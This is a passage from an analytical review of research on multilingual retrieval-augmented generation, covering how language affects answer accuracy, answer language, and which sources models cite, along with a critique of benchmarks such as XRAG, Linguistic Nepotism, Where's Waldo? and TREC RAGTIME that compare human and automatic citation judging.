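Questions that require two documents are harder. *XRAG*, the benchmark with the question about Olympic gold medals, has 1,000 questions for English-only documents and 300 for each of four mixed-language pairs. Liu and colleagues based the questions on news from June to November 2024, after the tested models' training data ended. GPT-4o drafted each question from two related articles, and human annotators checked it. The models received those two articles and six distracting ones. Without any articles, they answered 6% to 15% of the English questions correctly, so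 few of the answers could have come from memory.

GPT-4o answered 62.4% of questions correctly when both the questions and the documents were in English. When the documents stayed in English but the questions were in German, Spanish, Chinese or Arabic, its average fell to 55.5%. Mistral Large fell from 43.3% with English questions to 18.9% with Arabic ones. Part of that drop comes from answers in the wrong language, which count as errors and which Mistral gave most often.

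In the mixed-language setting, the models rarely answered in the wrong language. To find other causes of error, Liu and colleagues converted the task to English in stages. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 57.6% to 58.3% with the question in English, 61.2% with the necessary articles also in English, and 61.6% with everything in English. They therefore attribute the difficulty to reasoning across languages.

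Their explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't isolate reasoning, because translating an article makes it easier to understand as well as to combine with another. The results of Qi and colleagues make simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation, although they tested only questions that one passage could answer. The effect is also modest, at three points across 1,200 questions. All five models in *XRAG* are now outdated, but the newer agents that Lu and colleagues tested also lost 4 to 13 points when they received translated evidence directly.

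### Answering in the wrong language

A model can also find the right fact but write it in a language the user didn't choose. In *Not All Languages are Equal*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed how much this can affect scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48.5 out of 100 when they accepted answers in any language, but 14.9 when the answer had to be in the language of the question. Telling the model to find the answer in the documents first, then reply in the user's language, raised the scores to 59.1 and 19.1.

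Li, Xu and Xie (2026), in *Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested how the language of retrieved passages affects the language in which Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answer. They kept the question, instructions and worked examples in one language and changed only the language of the passages. In one test with Chinese questions, 92.0% of the answers were in Chinese when the passages were too, but only 68.4% when the passages were in English.

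When the models drifted into the wrong language, it was usually English, even if the passages were in Arabic or Russian. On one of the three datasets, English accounted for 62% to 100% of the wrong-language answers, depending on the combination of languages. The switch often came partway through the reasoning, after the model had started in the right language.

Li and colleagues are partly right to argue that the models understood the passages and failed only in writing the answers. When the passages were in a foreign language, GPT-4o judged that between 42% and 63% of the answers matched the correct one in meaning, regardless of the answer's language. Many answers that looked wrong were therefore right, but drift alone can't explain the large share that were wrong in any language.

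The most common problem in drifted answers was that the model spelled or transliterated a name differently from the reference answer, which happened in 55% to 74% of cases. The study didn't look at citations, but a name changed this way in a citation would make the source harder to find.

The paper's fix, Soft Constrained Decoding, makes words from other languages less likely at each step without forbidding them. Li and colleagues report that it improved language choice and answer quality. But it could make references less usable. An English answer that cites a Greek book should give the title in Greek letters, and a penalty on Greek text would push the model towards translating or transliterating it. A developer who wanted both consistent answers and usable references would probably have to exempt the references from the penalty.

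## Experiments on which document a model cites

Even when a search finds the original document, the model may cite a different one. In experiments, models cite the right document less reliably when it isn't in the language of the question. The main study attributes this to a preference for some languages, but much of the effect could arise because the models it tested read foreign text less well. Newer models rarely miss a fact just because it is in another language, but when two documents disagree, they strongly favour the one in the language of the question.

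A wrong choice at this stage often produces a swapped source. In the invented example of the village wells, an assistant that finds both the Bengali report and the World Health Organization's fact sheet might take the figure of thirty-one from the report but cite the fact sheet.

### Translating one passage at a time

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, designed a test that isolates the choice of source from the rest of a model's work. It has four steps:

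1. The researchers took 270 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", each with a few short English web passages that people had collected to answer it. Google Translate put the passages into Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian, Spanish and Swahili.
2. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short answer to each question from the English passages, with citations after its sentences.
3. For sentences with a single citation, three other models picked the passage that best supported the sentence, and an entailment model checked that the cited passage did support it. The researchers kept a sentence if at least two of the three agreed with o3's choice and it passed the entailment check. This left 792 sentences.
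4. Each tested model received the question, the numbered passages and one of these sentences, followed by an opening bracket. If passage 2 is the correct source, the model should continue with "2".

The researchers repeated the last step with the correct passage in each language and left all the other passages in English. For each language ℓ, citation accuracy is the share of sentences for which the model's most likely next token (the next piece of text it would write) is the correct number:

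Acc(ℓ) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[ĉᵢ(ℓ) = cᵢ]

Here *n* is 792, cᵢ is the number of the correct passage for sentence *i*, and ĉᵢ(ℓ) is the model's choice when that passage is in language ℓ. The bracketed term counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The gap from English is:

Δ(ℓ) = Acc(ℓ) − Acc(English)

A negative gap means the model cites a passage less reliably in that language than in English. The table gives the accuracy for English and four of the other languages.

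| Model | English | French | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 62.9% | 59.5% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 41.3% | 30.4% |
| Aya23 8B | 60.0% | 48.5% | 43.2% | 27.2% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 83.0% | 76.0% | 72.6% | 65.4% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2% | 79.0% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9% | 77.4% | 67.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |

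All six models were less accurate in each of the eight other languages than in English, and 47 of the 48 gaps were statistically significant. Gemma 3 27B was the most accurate with Swahili passages, but translating the correct passage from English into Swahili still lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 74.0%, a loss of about 97 correct citations across 792 sentences. Aya23 8B fell from 60.0% to 22.4%, a loss of about 298.

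Aya23's lack of official support for Swahili may explain some of its loss, but Qwen3 14B officially supports the language and still lost 28 points. The gaps were largest when the correct passage was in the middle of the list, where models tend to miss information anyway.

Some errors may be harmless, because all the passages were relevant to the question and the entailment model checked only the one that o3 had cited. Another passage may therefore support the same sentence. The test counts it as an error to choose such a passage (a stand-in source), just as it does to choose one that doesn't support the sentence (a swapped source).

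A model could also fail by continuing with something other than a passage number. To rule this out, Ki and colleagues ran a version in which models could choose only valid numbers. Every model was still most accurate with English passages, but Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy with them dropped from 85.9% to 51.0%, and the paper doesn't explain why. Removing invalid options can't turn a correct first choice into a wrong one, so something else about the set-up must have changed, which weakens the check.

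### Questions in other languages

When the question is in another language, models mostly don't cite English passages more reliably, which suggests that they don't simply favour English. Ki and colleagues translated the questions and had o3 write new answers in each language from the translated passages. They then tested four arrangements, with the correct passage in either English or the language of the question, and the other passages also in one or the other.

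In 28 of the 48 combinations of model and language, counting one tie, accuracy was highest when the correct passage was in the language of the question and the rest were in English. When the other passages were in English, switching the correct one from English to the language of the question raised accuracy in 38 of the 48 combinations.

The pattern has exceptions. For Chinese questions, none of the six models did best with this arrangement. Llama 3.3 70B did best with it in only two languages, and its scores for the four arrangements were never more than about four points apart.

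Ki and colleagues repeated the comparison with Wikipedia passages that people had originally written in the eight languages, so this time the English versions were the translations. In every language tested, all six models cited the correct passage more reliably when it was in its original language. For Bengali questions, Qwen3 14B scored 89.9% with the original Bengali passages and 71.6% when the correct one was in English.

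This is mildly encouraging in the case of the village wells, because someone who asks in Bengali is more likely to get a citation to the Bengali report than someone who asks in English, provided the search finds the report.

### Preference or poorer reading?

Ki and colleagues interpret lower accuracy as evidence of a preference against citing a language. But accuracy would also fall if the model had no preference and understood the translated passage less well. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (Da Silva and Eicher, 2026) found that models give worse answers on average when the same content and question are in a language other than English, so poorer comprehension is a realistic alternative explanation.

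The fix depends on the cause. An instruction to treat all languages equally might help if the model has a preference, but a model that can't follow the Swahili passage would need better Swahili or a translation.

The results for other query languages rule out the simplest version of the reading explanation. These models presumably read English better than Bengali, yet for Bengali questions they were usually more accurate with a Bengali source. But it may just be easier to match a sentence to a passage in the same language. In both tests, o3 wrote the sentence in the language of the question, from passages in that language. The sentence and its source therefore shared names, figures and phrases, and translating the source would remove some of that overlap. Ki and colleagues found that English questions were about as similar to the correct passage in translation as in English, but they don't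 report the same comparison for the sentence the model had to match.

In a more informative check, Ki and colleagues translated all the passages for a question into the same non-English language. Averaged over the 48 combinations, the gap from the all-English score shrank from 13.1 to 9.0 points. They take the remaining gap as evidence that the preference for English persists. It seems better evidence that models read other languages less well, since there were no English passages to favour.

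On that view, competition from English passages explains at most about a third of the original gap. This estimate is rough, because translation also makes the wrong passages harder to read. The share also varies a lot. Aya23's gap fell from 32.8 to 11.7 points for Bengali, but only from 37.6 to 31.1 for Swahili.

#### One relevant and one irrelevant passage

Ki and colleagues claim that models will cite a less relevant passage because of the language it is in. To test this, they used 231 English questions with two Wikipedia passages each. Human annotators had marked one passage as relevant and the other as irrelevant, though the irrelevant one was often on a related topic. The researchers then translated one of the two passages.

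When the relevant passage was in another language, accuracy fell below the all-English score in 41 of 48 combinations. When the irrelevant passage was in another language, accuracy rose in 47 and stayed the same in one. In one example, the question is how long Ethiopia's Omo River is. A Korean passage gives the length as 760 kilometres, while an English one describes the river's tributaries but not its length. The model cited the English passage, so a reader who followed the citation would find a page about the right river that doesn't answer the question.

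A preference for English and poorer reading of Korean both predict this result, so it can't distinguish between them. A model that reads Korean badly will more often miss a relevant Korean passage and will less often be misled by an irrelevant one. Showing a preference would require evidence that the model understood the Korean passage and still cited the English one.

The effect is also modest. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on average when the relevant passage was in another language. Llama 3.3 70B still chose the relevant passage at least 92% of the time in every language. Aya23 had the largest loss, dropping from 170 correct choices to 131 with Swahili. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better with Swahili than with English, which neither explanation predicts. *Linguistic Nepotism* says in its introduction that models "frequently" cite irrelevant English documents, but its abstract says "sometimes",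 which fits these numbers better.

#### Bad translations

In the main test, the English passages were originals and the passages in other languages were machine translations, so the effects of poor translation could be mistaken for a preference for English. Ki and colleagues scored the translations with an automatic quality measure and found almost no correlation between a passage's score and whether models cited it correctly. Bengali translations scored relatively well, even though Bengali had the second-largest average gap.

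Their test with a second translation system, TowerInstruct 7B, suggests that translation quality does affect citation accuracy when it is low enough. When TowerInstruct replaced Google Translate, the average quality score for Arabic passages fell from 0.511 to 0.311, and Llama 3.3 70B's citation accuracy for Arabic fell from 67.3% to 21.1%. All six models scored between 15% and 27% with the worse translations. The near-zero correlations may only mean that the automatic score doesn't distinguish well between better and worse Google translations.

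A small test of a more complete system offers better evidence that translation errors aren't the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B wrote reports in answer to English questions, using documents originally in Chinese, Persian and Russian. When the researchers translated everything into English, 34.4% of its sentences had citations that fully supported them. When they left the documents in one language untranslated, the share was 27.9% for Chinese, 23.2% for Russian and 13.3% for Persian. The model cited better with the English versions even though those were the ones containing translation errors. This weakens the case for having such a model work directly from originals, but it doesn't show why English worked better.

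Ki and colleagues also estimated how much each passage influenced the model by removing different combinations of sentences from the passages and measuring how this changed the probability that the model would write the statement in question. For every model, the most influential sentence was most likely to come from the correct passage when that passage was in English. The bias therefore seems to affect which passages the model uses as well as which it cites. But a passage that a model reads poorly would also influence it less, so the result fits both explanations.

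The study clearly shows that these models cite less accurately across languages, but not how much of that is due to preference. Its test is also very different from ordinary use. Each model only had to pick the digit of one of fewer than ten short passages, after a sentence that another model had written. An AI assistant writes its own sentences and often cites links or titles. All six models tested are now well behind the best ones.

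### When documents in two languages disagree

*Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same first author as *Linguistic Nepotism*, comes closer to separating the two explanations and includes newer models. The researchers collected Wikipedia edits in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Bengali that added a fact missing from the English article. They turned these into about 12,000 questions, each in English and in the language of the edit. To keep models from answering from memory, they tested each model only on facts dated after its training data ended and only on questions it got wrong without the articles.

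Each model received the two full articles and one question. In the first condition, only the foreign-language article contained the fact. In the second, the researchers had a language model write a false version of the fact into the English article. For example, the Japanese article on the cartoon character Cinnamoroll gives 3 March 2023 as the date the character's YouTube channel opened, and the altered English article gives 7 April. The table shows how often models cited the foreign-language article.

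| Model | Fact only in foreign article, foreign-language question | Fact only in foreign article, English question | Articles disagree, foreign-language question | Articles disagree, English question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.6% | 97.7% | 89.9% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.3% | 94.5% | 80.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.2% | 94.2% | 77.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 89.9% | 62.3% | 17.1% |
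| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 59.0% | 65.6% | 14.4% |

The first condition resembles the earlier test with one relevant and one irrelevant passage, since the English article covers the subject but lacks the fact. GPT-5.5 cited the right article for 97.7% of English questions. At least in this set-up, the newest models now rarely choose an article for its language over its relevance. Small models still have this problem. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which were in both studies, cited the right article for only 59.0% and 66.7% of English questions.

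In the second condition, the language of the question made a 70-point difference to which article GPT-5.5 cited. Poor reading can't explain much of that difference, because the same model had almost no trouble using the foreign articles when they were the only source of the fact. This is good evidence of a preference for articles in the language of the question. When the researchers swapped the facts, putting the true one in the English article and the false one in the foreign article, models still mostly gave the answer from the article in the question's language.

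In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) found the same general tendency with news texts in five languages. They also found a general bias against information in Russian that was consistent across prompt languages.

These citations aren't necessarily swapped sources. If a model gives the English article's date for the YouTube channel and cites that article, the citation passes the support test, but the reader isn't told that the sources disagree. If *Swasthya Barta* corrected its figure but an uncredited English translation kept the old one, an assistant with both pages would probably give the old figure to someone who asked in English, and cite the translation as support.

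Models might have mentioned the conflict more often if the prompt had left them free to cite both articles. It told them to put a document number at the end of the answer, and the citation rates suggest that they nearly always gave just one. The conflicts were also artificial, though Ki, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in answers when they added other web pages to the two articles.

In a control, both articles contained the same fact, and the answers hardly depended on the language of the question. But the paper doesn't report which article the models cited in this case, so it leaves open how often newer models cite a stand-in source when the original and a page in the user's language agree.

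### What happens inside the model

Ki, Carpuat and colleagues investigated whether models initially choose an English passage to cite and later correct that choice. They used the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and this technique shows which token the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer.

They found no sign of this. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no passage numbers appeared in the first 17. Right and wrong numbers both emerged around layers 18 to 20 and peaked at layer 22. After that, the count of wrong choices stayed about the same, while the count of right ones grew as the model settled cases where it had not yet produced a valid number. The researchers conclude that the model rarely abandons a wrong choice. That is likely, but the counts are totals over all sentences, so some switches in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

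Other models behaved differently. Qwen3 14B produced no clear choice until its last three layers, and in Aya23 wrong choices generally outnumbered right ones. The method shows roughly when a choice becomes visible, but not what caused the choice.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied a more basic decision, namely whether Llama 3.1 8B adds a citation at all. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated one. Then they copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how this changed its preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. If *D* is the strength of that preference, the effect of the copied part is:

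score = (*D* after copying − *D* with unrelated document) / (*D* with relevant document − *D* with unrelated document)

When the copy goes from the relevant run into the unrelated one, a score of 1 means the copy fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

Many parts of the model contributed, and no single one was enough to produce a citation. Matching names was an important early step. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" was identical in both runs, but copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other could restore or prevent the citation. The model had apparently marked the word as also appearing in the document. Its internal state at the answer was not among the most decisive factors.

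Van Dort and Heuss suspect that the model may cite a document because a name matches, without having taken the answer from it. They couldn't confirm this because they didn't trace how the model produced its answers. If they are right, the model could cite a document that mentions the right name but doesn't contain the fact, as it did with the English passage on the Omo River.

The study covers only English. Its questions come from two English datasets, and most of the work involved one document at a time, so it doesn't show how a model chooses between documents in different languages. Mismatches in script, such as between a name in Bengali script and the same name in an English question, can't be the main cause of the gaps in the first study, because Swahili uses the Latin alphabet and had the largest average gap.

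*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal signals behind right and wrong citations in two small Llama models. The documents came from a multilingual collection, but the models received English machine translations, so this study isn't cross-lingual either. The larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, made 572 citations in its reports, and another model judged 107 of them wrong.

Earlier work had blamed such errors on models relying too much on memory, but Dassen and colleagues found that the parts of the model associated with stored knowledge were more active when a citation was correct. They suggest that the model uses its memory to confirm what it reads. If so, citations may be less reliable for little-known facts, such as a village water test reported only in Bengali, because the model has nothing to confirm them with. However, the study didn't compare well-known and obscure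 facts.

The signals are too weak to identify bad citations reliably. The best detector for the 8B model caught 69% of the wrong ones, but only a third of the citations it flagged were wrong. To test its readers, the paper also cites Shakespeare in its introduction for a claim about how citations increase trust, and the closing note reveals that this false citation was deliberate. The *Sonnets* are a well-chosen swapped source because they are real and do deal with trust.

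Only *Where's Waldo?* looked inside the models for the source of their preference for documents in the language of the question. Ki, Zhang and colleagues examined the attention heads of three small models, which carry information from one part of a text to another, and searched for heads whose effect on the answer changed with the question's language. When the articles disagreed, these models followed the foreign article about 60 points more often for foreign-language questions than for English ones. Switching off the eight heads ranked highest by the search in each model reduced this difference by 4.8 points on average, compared with 1.3 or 2.1 points for eight random heads, depending on the method. The selected heads therefore play some part, but most of the preference must come from elsewhere in the model.

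## Benchmarks in which people judge the citations

In controlled experiments, researchers compare a model's citation with one they have already picked as correct. Some benchmarks are closer to ordinary use. The system writes its own sentences and chooses its own sources, and people then read the cited documents. In the most recent of these benchmarks to cover several languages, the citations in the best run fully supported 64% of its sentences according to the judgments presented as human, and 93% according to an automatic judge. The true figure may be between the two, because a language model supplied almost a third of the judgments presented as human and seems to have been strict.

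### Who can judge a citation in another language

Suppose an English answer cites the invented Bengali report on the village wells. Someone who reads both languages can compare the two directly, but someone who reads only one needs the other text translated.

Translating the sources makes it much easier to recruit judges, but the judges then check answers against the translation instead of the original. If the translation drops the word "reportedly", a judge may accept an answer that states as fact something the original newspaper article only relayed. Bilingual judges avoid this problem, but they are scarce and expensive, and for many pairs of languages a benchmark's budget could cover only one or two.

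### XOR-AttriQA

XOR-AttriQA, a dataset Muller and colleagues released in 2023, relies on translation throughout. The team took questions in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu and had CORA, a now outdated question-answering system, answer them. Raters saw a question, CORA's answer and one of the passages CORA had received. They first said whether they could understand the question and answer, and then whether the passage supported the answer. Three raters judged each of the roughly 10,000 examples, and the majority decided.

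The raters worked either in the language of the question or entirely in English, with translations from Google Translate. Muller and colleagues treated the first condition as the standard because it is closer to what a user would see.

Individual raters agreed with the majority in 86% to 98% of cases, depending on the language and condition. These figures overstate how often raters agreed with each other, because each rater's vote counts toward the majority. Three people answering by coin toss would agree with their own majority 75% of the time. According to the paper's text, agreement was higher among the Telugu speakers than the English speakers, but its table lists 90.3% for the Telugu speakers and 98.4% for the English speakers.

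Translation seems to have caused little trouble. Judgments in the two conditions differed no more often for translated passages than for the rest, except in Russian, and the researchers traced none of the differences to a translation error. But one of the paper's examples is mistranslated. The Japanese question asks whether Karl Marx belonged to "the historical school", a movement in economics, while the English version asks whether he was a historian.

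### Right answers without support

In the best-known result, between 7% and 47% of the answers that exactly matched the reference answer had no support in any passage that CORA had received. The paper doesn't report how many answers this covers, but its percentages imply the counts in the table.

| Language | Matching answers (implied) | Without a supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 49 | 46.9% |
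| Bengali | 55 | 32.7% |
| Russian | 40 | 32.5% |
| Finnish | 56 | 19.6% |
| Telugu | 58 | 6.9% |

The 47% is therefore 23 of 49 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 61%. The difference between Japanese and Telugu is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the languages in between is unreliable.

A system can be right without evidence in several ways. It may guess, and a guess is correct about half the time on yes-or-no questions. CORA answered "yes" to the question about Marx after receiving a passage on Marxism that doesn't address it. A system may also have learned the answer in training, or the passage may supply only part of the evidence. When asked for the mother tongue of the Marma people, CORA correctly answered "Burmese", but the passage describes the Burmese language without mentioning the Marma, so a reader couldn't use it to confirm the answer.

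A passage can also support an answer that doesn't match the reference. CORA answered "the skin" to a Telugu question about the largest organ in the human body, and the passage agrees, but the reference answer is the liver. About 19% of the Telugu answers that didn't match the reference had a supporting passage. A benchmark that scores only whether answers match the reference would miss both kinds of case.

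English passages contributed little, though they made up 49% of the passages that the search returned for Bengali questions and 40% for Telugu ones. Only 3.3% of Bengali answers and 0.3% of Telugu answers were supported by an English passage but not by one in their own language. Either the English passages rarely contained the answer, or CORA rarely used them when they did. The ratings were also useful for training automatic detectors of unsupported answers, which the next section covers.

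### How RAGTIME works

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a yearly series of contests called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems write English reports from news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The news collection has about a million articles in each language, published between August 2021 and July 2024.

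Each request describes the user and what they want to know. In one, an archaeologist leading an expedition asks for a report on theories about how the Incas built Machu Picchu. Every request came in two versions, one limiting the report to 2,000 characters and the other to 10,000. People judged only the short reports, because judging the long ones would have cost too much, and they did so for only 34 of the 61 requests.

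NIST's assessors could all read English, and each could also read one of the other languages. They worked in four steps:

1. They read documents that the systems had found or cited, in the original language, and wrote down the useful facts in English.
2. They turned the most important facts into "nuggets", which are short questions with answers that a good report should contain. There were 16 per request on average.
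3. For each sentence and each document it cited, an assessor who could read the document decided whether it supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all.
4. They marked which nuggets each sentence contained.

So the third step uses bilingual readers, where XOR-AttriQA used translations. The two main scores for a report are:

sentence support = sentences that every cited document fully supports / all sentences

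nugget coverage = nuggets that appear in a supported sentence / all nuggets

A third score, F1, combines them and is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × support × coverage / (support + coverage)

The requirement that *every* cited document support the whole sentence is strict but reasonable. Lawrie and colleagues explain that when a document supports only part of a sentence, nobody knows which part lacks support. However, the rule can penalize reports that combine evidence from several languages. The *XRAG* question about Olympic gold medals, for example, needs one German article and one English article. A sentence that gave the answer and cited both would count as unsupported, since neither article is enough by itself. A system could avoid the penalty by giving the two dates in separate sentences, or by finding a single article that makes the comparison.

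### Human and automatic scores

Lawrie and colleagues also scored the reports with Auto-ARGUE, in which the language model Llama 3 70B applies the same rules using the assessors' nuggets. The table compares the two sets of scores for some of the short reports. The first five runs used all four languages, and WueRAG used only English documents. (A run is one system's full set of reports.)

| Run | Support, mostly human | Support, automatic | Coverage, mostly human | Coverage, automatic |
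|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins, Crucible (best version) | 64.3% | 93.4% | 17.8% | 34.7% |
| Track organisers | 55.0% | 77.1% | 22.7% | 49.8% |
| GenAIus, cluster version | 52.1% | 76.4% | 21.8% | 39.3% |
| NC State, round-robin version | 31.2% | 73.2% | 23.2% | 42.6% |
| Central South University (best version) | 12.7% | 18.3% | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| WueRAG | 53.0% | 79.7% | 15.2% | 36.5% |

Crucible's 64.3% is the highest mostly human support score of any run. Across the 46 multilingual runs with both scores, support averages 41% on the mostly human scale and 73% on the automatic one. The automatic score was higher in all but one run.

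Coverage was low on either scale. The best run, from NC State, covered 23% of the nuggets, or fewer than four of the 16 in a typical request. Poor citations are part of the reason, because a nugget counts only if the sentence containing it has full support.

The F1 scores on the mostly human scale look about half as high as they should be. For the organisers' run, support of 55.0% and coverage of 22.7% would give an F1 of about 0.32, but the overview reports 0.145. The other runs show the same pattern, while the automatic F1 scores fit the formula, so the calculation probably left out the formula's factor of 2. The omission wouldn't change the order of the runs, but it would make the gap between human and automatic F1 look larger than it is.

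Automatic judging is better at ranking systems than at measuring how good they are. For sentence support, the two rankings put about 83% of pairs of runs in the same order (Kendall's τ = 0.663), compared with about 50% for unrelated rankings. The scores agreed less well on individual requests.

Other automatic judges have so far done no better than Auto-ARGUE. RAG4Reports, a 2026 workshop, invited teams to reproduce the human ranking of the RAGTIME systems, using either the original documents or English translations. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues report a τ of 0.636 for Auto-ARGUE and 0.559 for the best entry, which was their own. Ranking the systems by the length of their reports gave 0.222. The winning entry used a small entailment model to check each sentence against only the first document it cited. On individual requests, its scores correlated with the human scores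 at only 0.168, compared with 0.607 for Auto-ARGUE. The results don't separate entries that used translations from those that used originals, so they don't show which work better for automatic judging.

### The missing judgments

For the human support scores, assessors were supposed to make 25,032 judgments about citations, but an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of them (32%) undone. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini made those instead, so NIST's *Runs* (2025) lists the results as "almost-human".

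To check the model, Lawrie and colleagues had it repeat 1,000 judgments that people had already made. It accepted 81% of the citations that people had judged supported, and people had accepted 82% of the citations it accepted. They then recalculated the support scores twice, counting every missing judgment as "supported" the first time and "not supported" the second. For individual requests, the published scores correlated at 0.21 with the first version and 0.98 with the second. The researchers conclude that the model was very strict.

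A correlation doesn't show how far apart the scores are, but a rough calculation shows how much the missing judgments might affect the gap. Crucible cited one document per sentence. If the missing judgments were spread evenly and the model rejected every one, people judged 68.2% of Crucible's sentences. For a score of 64.3%, they must have accepted 0.643 / 0.682, or 94%, of the sentences they saw, which would match the automatic score of 93.4%. The same calculation raises the average of the 46 runs from 41% to about 59%, still well below the automatic 73%. Allowing for teams that cite several documents per sentence would raise it a little further.

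The overview doesn't rule out this extreme case, although the check on 1,000 judgments suggests that the model would have accepted many of the missing citations if they were good. The gap between 64% and 93% is therefore weak evidence that the automatic judge was wrong about Crucible in particular. NIST's *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) links to the judgments for each run, so someone could recalculate the scores from the human judgments alone.

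People also make mistakes, and at least some of these are in the other direction, which would make the human scores too high. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) used the assessors' labels to infer which documents contained which nuggets, then asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each document contained the nugget. The model rejected 28% of the inferred pairs. The researchers read 60 of the rejected pairs and found that the document contained the nugget in only 17. If all the pairs that the model accepted were correct, about a fifth of the inferred pairs would be wrong.

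### Is citation accuracy nearly solved?

Lawrie and colleagues conclude that citation accuracy is fast becoming a solved problem "as long as systems include reasonable checks". This fits the automatic scores, in which nine multilingual runs reached 92% or higher, but not the mostly human scores, in which only 14 of the 47 reached 50%.

The optimistic sentence may predate the human scores. An earlier version of Lawrie and colleagues' overview contains the same conclusion, and one passage describes the human judging of citations as still to come.

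There is also little evidence about which checks help. NIST's *Proceedings* (2025) includes the participants' own summaries. WueRAG required the model to cite a document for each factual claim and then deleted any sentence it couldn't verify. Its support score was 53.0%, better than most runs but still far from full support, even though it worked only with English documents. Crucible, which scored highest, collects questions and answers from the documents and then writes the report from those. Its summary doesn't mention a separate citation check.

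Crucible seems to be good at citing whether the scores are automatic or mostly human, since versions of it also take the top four places for mostly human support. Its design might still suit the automatic judge, because its team includes three of the track's organisers and the first author of the Auto-ARGUE paper. The difference between its automatic and mostly human scores is 37 points, slightly larger than the average of 33.

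It seems that the best systems cite well, perhaps very well, but that the typical system in 2025 still wrote many sentences its sources didn't fully support.

### Which languages the systems cited

The collection is evenly divided among the four languages, but most teams cited English documents far more than the others. The table shows each language's share of the distinct documents cited in an average short report. It leaves out a ninth team, Adam Mickiewicz University, because the overview misprints its English figure.

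| Team | English | Chinese | Arabic | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central South University | 34% | 15% | 32% | 18% |
| GenAIus | 42% | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| Johns Hopkins, reranking team | 43% | 22% | 22% | 13% |
| Johns Hopkins, Crucible | 45% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| NC State | 46% | 25% | 18% | 11% |
| Track organisers | 48% | 21% | 19% | 12% |
| Johns Hopkins, multi-agent team | 53% | 18% | 20% | 9% |
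| IDA Center for Computing Sciences | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This doesn't prove that the systems favoured English over equally good documents. The English articles average about 3,100 characters, compared with 1,740 for Arabic and 1,660 for Russian, so each may contain more of the facts. The requests may also suit the English press better. The assessors only made sure that at least two of the four languages had essential information on each topic.

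The mix of languages among the cited sources is partly a design choice. The IDA Center for Computing Sciences cited only English sources in its short reports but drew almost equally on the four languages in its long ones.

Comparing the multilingual runs with the English-only ones doesn't show how much citation accuracy drops when the source is in a foreign language. The best multilingual run had higher support than the best English-only run, 64.3% against 53.0%, but no team entered both contests, and the multilingual systems could cite as many English documents as they liked. Ten of the 14 English-only runs came from a single team using small models. Another team submitted each report as one very long sentence with 50 citations, which could hardly pass a rule that every cited document must support the whole sentence.

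Coverage isn't comparable either, because the nuggets came from all four languages. An English-only system could not find a fact that only the Russian press had reported.

Two pairs of runs from the Johns Hopkins multi-agent team may offer a cleaner comparison, in which the system stays the same and only the documents change. The names in each pair differ only in "mt" (presumably machine translation) and "natv" (native). Support was 48.7% with translations and 47.6% with originals in one pair, and 39.4% and 41.7% in the other. These differences are small and point in opposite directions. According to NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025), the organisers' run, which had the highest F1 from mostly human judging, used no machine translation of documents. The earlier test by Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, in which Llama 3.3 70B cited much better from translations, may therefore reflect that model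 more than systems in general.

Sorting the published judgments by the language of the cited document would be a more direct test. Even then, a system might cite foreign-language sources mainly for harder facts, which would make those citations look worse.

The next round, RAGTIME 2026, drops the English-only contest, replaces Arabic with Spanish, and adds a task in which systems predict which questions a report should answer. These changes won't make the comparison easier. No results seem to be public yet.

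### The NeuCLIR pilot

A year before RAGTIME, mostly the same organisers ran a smaller trial, described in *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025). Each English report could cite news in only one language, either Chinese, Persian or Russian. Four teams submitted 17 runs for each language. Assessors judged the citations for about 20 requests per language, with up to two cited documents per sentence.

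| Language of the documents | Sentence support, best run | Sentence support, average of 17 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 84.0% | 50.9% |
| Persian | 91.9% | 54.4% |
| Russian | 87.4% | 48.9% |

A Johns Hopkins system using GPT-4o had the best run in all three languages. Persian has much less text online than Chinese or Russian, yet the reports based on Persian news had the highest support. The differences are small and could come from the assessors or the articles, but they are no evidence that citations to Persian sources were worse. By contrast, in the test by Ki, Carpuat and colleagues, Persian documents produced the fewest fully supported sentences.

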